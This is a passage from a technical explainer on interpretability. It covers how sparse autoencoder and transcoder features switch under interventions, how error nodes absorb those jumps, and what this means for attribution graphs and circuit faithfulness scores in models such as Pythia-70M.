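With 16 features, the SAE's whole active set, selecting again is worse than keeping the old active set. A likely reason is that when the estimates are poor, the second selection brings in wrong features, each with an activation near or above the cutoff, whereas the old active set leaves them at zero. On Li's own SAEs, where 16 features are half of the active set, selecting again still had the lower error, 0.458 against 0.551. Researchers who test attribution graphs often change whole groups of features at once and reverse their signs instead of setting them to zero. A prediction from a single Jacobian would be least reliable for such tests.

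Integrated gradients work far better here than in the earlier examples because they average gradients only along the smooth path through the block, ending at the pre-activations. Applying TopK exactly then accounts for the jump. Even for the full group of 16, using ten points instead of five reduces the error to 0.019.

This also explains why the attention correction from Kramár and colleagues barely improved Li's predictions until those predictions allowed features to switch. For single features set to zero on the main pair, recomputing the attention weights while keeping the active set fixed lowered the median error only from 0.739 to 0.731. When Li also selected the active features again, the correction lowered it from 0.121 to 0.072.

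*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about attention heads. It traces the main error of attribution patching to the downstream network's response, argues that corrections to the nonlinearity nearest the patched component are therefore incomplete, and adds a second-order term. The two findings are compatible because an attention head's output does not pass straight into a rule with jumps, and because attribution patching estimates an effect on the model's output, many layers after the activations that Li predicts.

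### Exact recomputation is often cheaper

Predicting the activations with the margin graph took longer than recomputing them exactly in most of Li's timings. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, 48 interventions at one token of the main pair took 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph and 2.93 with exact recomputation. With 768 interventions, the times were 12.4 and 6.5 milliseconds. On an Apple M4, the margin graph became faster at 192 interventions.

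Recomputation takes little compute here because it involves only one block and one token, and a graphics processor can run many altered copies at once. Li advises anyone who needs only the changed activations to recompute them. A linear method should have a larger advantage when each exact answer requires running many layers, as with a feature's effect on the final output, but errors from curvature can also build up over more layers.

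These timings suggest a simple check for missing edges in sparse feature circuits. A researcher could take the features with large node scores and no incoming edges, change the strongest earlier features one at a time, and run the model up to the feature being checked. This would give the true size of each edge, including any jump, for the features where it matters most.

### Graphs from different training runs

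Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds learn partly different features. Only about a fifth of the layer 3 features in one of Li's SAEs had a close match in another trained with a different seed. Researchers who compare attribution graphs across seeds therefore need a way to translate one graph into the other.

Li's method writes each feature of one SAE as a combination of up to 32 features of the other. Let $W$ be the encoder matrix of the later SAE and $V$ the matrix whose columns are the directions of the earlier SAE's features. The graph between all their features is $G = W P V$. If the two seeds are A and B, and the combinations are exact, then $V_A = V_B M$ and $W_A = N W_B$ for some matrices $M$ and $N$. Since $P$ belongs to the model and not to the SAEs,

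$$G_A = N W_B P V_B M = N G_B M$$

In practice the combinations are only approximate. Li scores a translated graph by the share of the original's squared size that it reproduces, so an exact translation scores 1. Over all features, the combinations scored 0.57, compared with 0.22 when each feature had to match a single counterpart.

An attribution graph contains only active features, so Li also scored the part of graph A that connects its active features. The score was 0.85 when translating from all of B's features, but 0.47 when translating from only those active on the same token. Much of what one SAE represents with active features thus corresponds to inactive features in the other.

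Most of the missing part comes from features near the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of B's inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11 percent. A tenth is about 1,600 features in each SAE, compared with only 32 active ones, so the loss does not come from a few features that narrowly missed the cutoff. A feature that appears in the graph from one training run but not another may therefore be below the cutoff in the second run, with its connections intact.

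This loss comes from leaving inactive features out of the graph. Changing the derivative of TopK would not affect it, because the edges in $G$ end at pre-activations.

### What this implies for JumpReLU and larger models

Li fixed the SAE pairs, the intervention sizes, the error measure and the criteria for success before testing any prediction, and reports that the method failed several of these criteria. The gap between the two graphs stayed above zero in all 2,000 resamplings of the tokens for every pair. The evidence is strong within its scope, but it comes from one preprint by one author on models with 6 and 12 layers. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares gradient attributions for SAE features with the effects of ablating and steering those features, but it does not test whether later features switch.

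For JumpReLU, selecting again means comparing each predicted pre-activation with its threshold. The exactness result still holds, because it requires only exact pre-activations. It is harder to infer from the TopK results how often JumpReLU features switch. Under TopK, the strongest of more than 30,000 inactive features is nearly always close to the cutoff, and every feature that enters pushes another out. JumpReLU features do not compete for a place, so they should switch less often.

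On the other hand, a JumpReLU SAE has thousands of thresholds that a pre-activation might cross. If an intervention moves feature $i$'s pre-activation by $\Delta_i$, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is again the density of its pre-activations at the threshold, the expected number of features that switch is roughly

$$\sum_i p_i(\theta_i)\,|\Delta_i|$$

provided the changes are small and unrelated to how close each feature is to its threshold. With 16,384 features, a density of 0.001 and a typical change of 0.05 (invented numbers), the sum is about 0.8, or nearly one switch per intervention. Researchers could estimate the densities for Gemma Scope from recorded pre-activations, and a sample of exact interventions would then show whether the estimate holds.

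## What do the error nodes absorb?

An error node holds the part of an activation vector missing from the SAE's reconstruction. Some of this is structure the SAE never learned. The rest includes features just below their thresholds, so the error jumps whenever one of them switches on. This jump cancels the one in the reconstruction, so the vector that later layers receive changes smoothly. An attribution method that ignores this cancellation can predict the features correctly and still get the model's output wrong.

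### The error jumps the other way

Since $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$, any change in the activation vector satisfies

$$\Delta\varepsilon = \Delta x - \Delta\hat{x}$$

The model computes $x$ without using the SAE, and its layers contain no jumps, so a small change upstream produces a small $\Delta x$. If a feature switches on or off and $\Delta\hat{x}$ is large, $\Delta\varepsilon$ must nearly cancel it.

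Suppose an SAE has a single feature, a threshold of 1, no offsets, and the same unit vector for its encoder row and decoder direction. If $x$ lies along that direction, one number describes it.

| Activation $x$ | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

When the activation rises by 0.02, from 0.99 to 1.01, the reconstruction rises by 1.01 and the error falls by 0.99. That 0.99 is the amount of the feature that the error contained while the feature was off.

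A feature can also switch on by mistake. Suppose $x$ has no component along a feature's direction, but its components along other directions push the feature's pre-activation over its threshold. The reconstruction then gains a component that $x$ does not have, and the error gains the same component with a minus sign. An error node can therefore contain real features that are below their thresholds, negative copies of features that are wrongly on, and structure the SAE has no feature for. These are added together, so the error vector does not show which part is which.

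Under TopK, when one feature replaces another in the top $k$, the newly active feature moves out of the error and the replaced feature moves into it. In the earlier example with $k = 1$, feature A's pre-activation falls from 2.0 to 1.8 and feature B's stays at 1.9. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and the pre-activations are the true amounts of A and B in $x$. Before the change, the SAE reconstructs 2.0 of A and the error holds 1.9 of B. After it, the SAE reconstructs 1.9 of B and the error holds 1.8 of A. The activation vector has moved by 0.2, but the reconstruction has moved by $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 1.9^2} = 2.76$.

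Li proves a lower bound for such swaps. If one feature enters the active set as another leaves, the two together change the reconstruction by at least

$$\theta_k\,\|v_{\text{in}} - v_{\text{out}}\| - 3R$$

where $\theta_k$ is the cutoff before the change, $v_{\text{in}}$ and $v_{\text{out}}$ are the unit directions of the two features, and $R$ is the largest change in any pre-activation. In the example the bound is 2.0 × 1.41 − 0.6 = 2.2. The first term does not depend on the size of the intervention, so the mismatch is relatively worst when a tiny intervention causes a swap.

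Li measured the mismatch in the five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. When an intervention changed the later active set, the features that switched on or off changed the reconstruction by a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation vector changed, depending on the pair. Counting all features, the ratio was 1.41 to 1.82. The reconstruction and the activation vector also changed in rather different directions, with median cosine similarities between 0.27 and 0.50.

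We can estimate from these figures how much the error changes. With a ratio of 1.6 and a cosine of 0.4, both near the middle of their ranges, $\Delta\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1 - 2 \times 1.6 \times 0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as long as $\Delta x$. The error would then change more than the activation vector does, even though the SAEs in Li's main pair leave only 12.5 and 14.8 percent of the variance unexplained. An SAE can reconstruct each activation well and still reconstruct small changes poorly. In the ReLU pair, the features that switched accounted for a change only 0.045 times as large as the change in the activation.

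### Frozen and recomputed errors

After an upstream change, a researcher can recompute a later SAE's error or freeze it at its original value. Recomputing the error cancels any jumps in the SAE's reconstruction, because the reconstruction and error then add up to the new activation vector. If the error is frozen, the jumps pass into the rest of the model.

In the one-feature example, when $x$ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, later layers receive 1.01 if the error is recomputed. If the error is frozen, they receive 0.99 + 1.01 = 2.00, because the feature appears in both the reconstruction and the old error. With the frozen error, a change of 0.02 in the model's activation therefore changes the input to later layers by 1.01.

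The choice between a frozen and a recomputed error also changes an earlier result. When A raised the metric by 1 per unit and B lowered it by 1 per unit, the effect of the swap was −3.9 and the ordinary gradient gave −0.2. The value −3.9 assumes a frozen error, so it counts only the change in the features. With a recomputed error, the output passed to later layers loses only 0.2 of A, so the effect is −0.2 and the gradient is exactly right.

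Freezing the error is correct for measuring the effect of the feature itself, as in the node scores of Marks and colleagues, but not for using the feature's change to estimate the whole effect of something upstream. The upstream change would have altered the error too.

The plural feature $d$ and the earlier feature $u$ show how the two routes add up. As before, the activation vector is a single number equal to $d$'s pre-activation, which $u$ raises from 0.8 to 4. The metric rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in that number. The error falls from 0.8 to 0 as $d$ switches on.

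| Route from $u$ to the metric | True effect | Edge score from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Through feature $d$ | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0 |
| Through the error node | 0.3 × (−0.8) = −0.24 | 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96 |
| Both together | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The gradient gives the correct total effect but divides it wrongly between $d$ and the error node. Because $d$ is off on the clean prompt, its edge score is zero, and the derivative of the error with respect to $x$ is 1. The gradient therefore assigns the whole effect of $u$ to the error node, with the wrong sign for that route. In a real SAE, only the part of $u$'s effect along $d$'s direction would be misassigned this way. A feature with a large node score and no incoming edges, next to an error node with strong incoming edges, would be a reason to suspect a switch.

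The table also shows that repairing edges one at a time can make their sum wrong. Applying JumpReLU again to the predicted pre-activation gives the correct edge of 1.2 into $d$. If the error node keeps its old edge of 0.96, the two sum to 2.16, more than twice the true effect. Repairing a feature's edge therefore requires a matching correction to the error node's edge, here from 0.96 to −0.24.

### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

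Li tested whether more accurate feature activations also give more accurate predictions of the model's output. The test used Pythia-70M and 200 subject-verb agreement prompts such as "The doctor behind the windows", where the second noun differs in number from the subject. The metric was the logit (the model's score for a token before scores are converted to probabilities) of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

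At the last token of each prompt, Li scaled each of the 16 active features in the layer 3 SAE by the same three factors as before. Li then predicted the activations in the layer 4 SAE, wrote them into the model with the error frozen at its original value, and ran the remaining layers. The table compares the resulting change in the metric with the true change. The first column of figures covers the 4,893 interventions whose true effect was at least 0.034 logits, a threshold Li set in advance.

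| Layer 4 feature activations | Mean error, 4,893 interventions | Mean error, all 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Same active set | 0.146 | 0.084 |
| Same active set, plus random extra features | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| No change | 0.237 | 0.127 |
| Exact activations | 0.269 | 0.169 |
| Selecting again (the margin graph) | 0.285 | 0.178 |

Selecting again predicted the feature activations far better, but it predicted the output worse than assuming no effect. It had the smaller error of the two graphs in only 22 percent of the interventions. These two methods ranked in the same order at all three intervention sizes.

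Even with exact feature activations, the patch's error was 0.269, so a more accurate way of selecting features could not have helped much. When Li also wrote the recomputed reconstruction error into the model, the patch reproduced the true change to within rounding. The frozen patches lacked the change in reconstruction error that cancels the jumps.

Keeping the active set fixed works better because it adds no jumps. It passes on the smooth part of the change that the active features pick up and omits the rest. Li also added only the entering features, as predicted by selecting again, to the fixed set's predictions. The mean error rose from 0.146 to 0.247, more than when the same number of randomly chosen features were added. A likely reason is double counting, since the frozen error already contains much of what an entering feature represents, while a random feature adds a direction less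 relevant to the verb.

Li added this test after the main results but fixed its criteria before seeing any outcome. Selecting again did not meet those criteria. The evidence covers one pair of SAEs, one task and changes to single features at the last token. Li had planned a second task, repeating a token from earlier in the prompt, but Pythia-70M preferred the right answer on only 44 percent of the practice prompts, below the required 70 percent. The mechanism is still general, because it follows from the identity $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$. How much it matters for a JumpReLU SAE depends on how many features switch and how high their thresholds are.

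### Chains through two layers

Freezing the error nodes reduces accuracy more when an effect passes through more than one SAE. Li predicted how changing a feature at layer 3 of Pythia-70M affects feature activations at layer 5, by way of layer 4. The table gives the median relative errors, where 1 is the error of predicting no change.

| What passes from layer 4 to layer 5 | Median error at layer 5 |
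|---|---|
| Decoded features, same active set | 0.884 |
| Decoded features, selecting again | 0.999 |
| Decoded features, exact activations | 0.996 |
| The activation vector's change, estimated with derivatives | 0.053 |
| The activation vector's exact change | 0.029 |

The last two rows select features again, but only at layer 5. Even exact feature activations at layer 4 predict almost nothing if the change in that layer's error is left out. Li advises carrying the change through the model as an activation vector and converting it to features only at the last layer.

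Li also split the predicted change at layer 4 according to how close the features were to the cutoff. Features far from the cutoff accounted for a median 30 percent of the true change in the activation vector, and features close to it for 14 percent. That leaves roughly half of the change outside the features, although medians do not add exactly. Sparse feature circuits can represent this remainder because their error nodes have incoming and outgoing edges, whereas a path drawn only through features omits it.

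### Removing error nodes from a circuit

Marks and colleagues measured how much their circuits rely on error nodes. They computed faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit preserves, for circuits of many sizes on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. They then repeated the calculation without the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs, and again without any error nodes.

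In both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. Marks and colleagues call this unsurprising. The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have written, so an error there can contain information from all of them, whereas an attention or MLP error contains only part of what one layer adds. When every layer has an SAE, information dropped by one reconstruction is also missing from the input to the next.

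The circuit sizes, about 100 nodes for Pythia-70M and 500 for Gemma-2-2B, include error nodes. In Pythia-70M each error node is a vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues therefore say that one cannot fairly compare a circuit containing error nodes with a circuit of neurons.

In a second test, removing a few nodes from the circuits while leaving all the error nodes in place was enough to eliminate the model's performance on the task. The error nodes are necessary for high performance, but they do not duplicate the information in the circuit's features. The test does not distinguish structure that the SAE never learned from features that were slightly below their thresholds, because averaging an error node removes both.

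### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In an attribution graph, the error is the difference between an MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction. The same cancellation occurs here. The MLP's output changes smoothly with its input, so when the reconstruction jumps, the error jumps by the same amount in the opposite direction. The graph has one error node per layer and token. Ameisen and colleagues write that these nodes "pop out of nowhere", since they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

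In some cases the error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a partly scrambled request for malware, which the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the inputs to the refusal features. They note that the prompt is unlike typical text, on which the transcoder should do better.

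They measure how much of a graph the features explain with two scores. Both use absolute edge weights, scaled in the same way as for the influence scores. The replacement score multiplies these weights along every path that ends at the output and adds up the paths that begin at a token embedding. The paths that begin at an error node make up the rest. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings and averages it over the nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. (It has nothing to do with the completeness property of integrated gradients.)

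Suppose every node gets three quarters of its input from features or embeddings and one quarter from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.75 however long the paths are. The replacement score is 0.75² = 0.56 if every path from an embedding takes two steps, and 0.75⁴ = 0.32 if every path takes four. Shorter paths therefore raise the replacement score even when the reconstructions are no better.

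This helps explain one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues. On the same prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The average path lengths from the capital-cities prompt were 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores.

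Pruning also affects the scores, because Ameisen and colleagues remove minor nodes to make graphs readable and count the removed nodes as error. For one graph of an acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the default 55. So part of the error in a published graph can come from features that the transcoder did find.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four cross-layer transcoders trained on Qwen3-8B-Base with 32,768 features per layer. The paper's own method pools the features of all 36 layers and keeps the 360 highest-scoring ones for each token, so difficult layers can have more active features. The scores are averages over 100 prompts and exclude prompts whose next token is easy to predict.

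| Activation rule | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, 10 per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers, fixed thresholds | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even in the best of these, about 38 percent of the path weight into the output begins at error nodes. The JumpReLU transcoder has the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. A graph with more active features has more paths that avoid error nodes, so the scores depend on more than the size of the error.

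The jump can also give two nearly identical prompts different scores, though the model does nearly the same thing on both. In the one-feature example, an activation of 0.99 reaches later layers entirely through the error node, and an activation of 1.01 entirely through the feature. Because the scores use absolute values, a feature that is wrongly on and the error that cancels it each count as influence, although together they contribute nothing.

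The local replacement model and the original respond very differently to a perturbation after several layers. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the frozen normalisation, but frozen errors may also contribute. In that comparison, the replacement model adds errors fixed at their original values while its features can switch, the combination that failed in Li's test.

### What earlier studies found in the error

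Researchers studied SAE errors before anyone connected them with switching features. In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced GPT-2 Small's activation vectors with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, so the model seemed unusually sensitive to the directions of the SAE's errors. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that the effect of SAE errors no longer looked unusually large when compared with a more realistic choice of random directions.

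Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. The part of the error that was not linearly predictable appeared to contain fewer unlearned features, which suggests that the SAE itself introduces some of the error.

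The one-feature example is consistent with both parts. Below the threshold, the error equals the activation, which is a linear relationship. At the threshold, the error drops to zero, which no linear function can reproduce. The example does not show how much of the measured error comes from features near their thresholds. Li's results give the best indication so far, but they concern how the error changes under an intervention, not what it contains.

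Larger dictionaries reduce the error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained variance fell in proportion to the number of features to the power −0.16, and to the number of active features to the power −0.13. Doubling the number of features lowered it by about 11 percent. If that trend continued beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features, so error nodes are likely to remain in circuits for some time.

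Leaving out the error nodes would be worse, because the circuit would then describe a model that performs worse than the real one, and the graph wouldn't show how much is missing. With error nodes the total stays exact. In the plural example, the feature and the error node together give 0.96. But you can't tell much from the total about how it is divided between the two, and in the error node, a feature about to switch on looks the same as one the SAE never learned.

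A researcher could separate some of these cases by examining pre-activations. For an inactive feature $i$ with a positive pre-activation $z_i$, the quantity $(g \cdot v_i)\,z_i$ estimates how much of the error node's effect that feature would explain, where $g$ is again the gradient of the metric at that point. For the plural feature on "The teacher", this is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, the error's entire effect. Summing this quantity over all inactive features would overcount, because many pre-activations are slightly positive when the feature is absent and because the directions overlap. Restricting the sum to features close to their thresholds would make it more reliable and identify the features most likely to switch.
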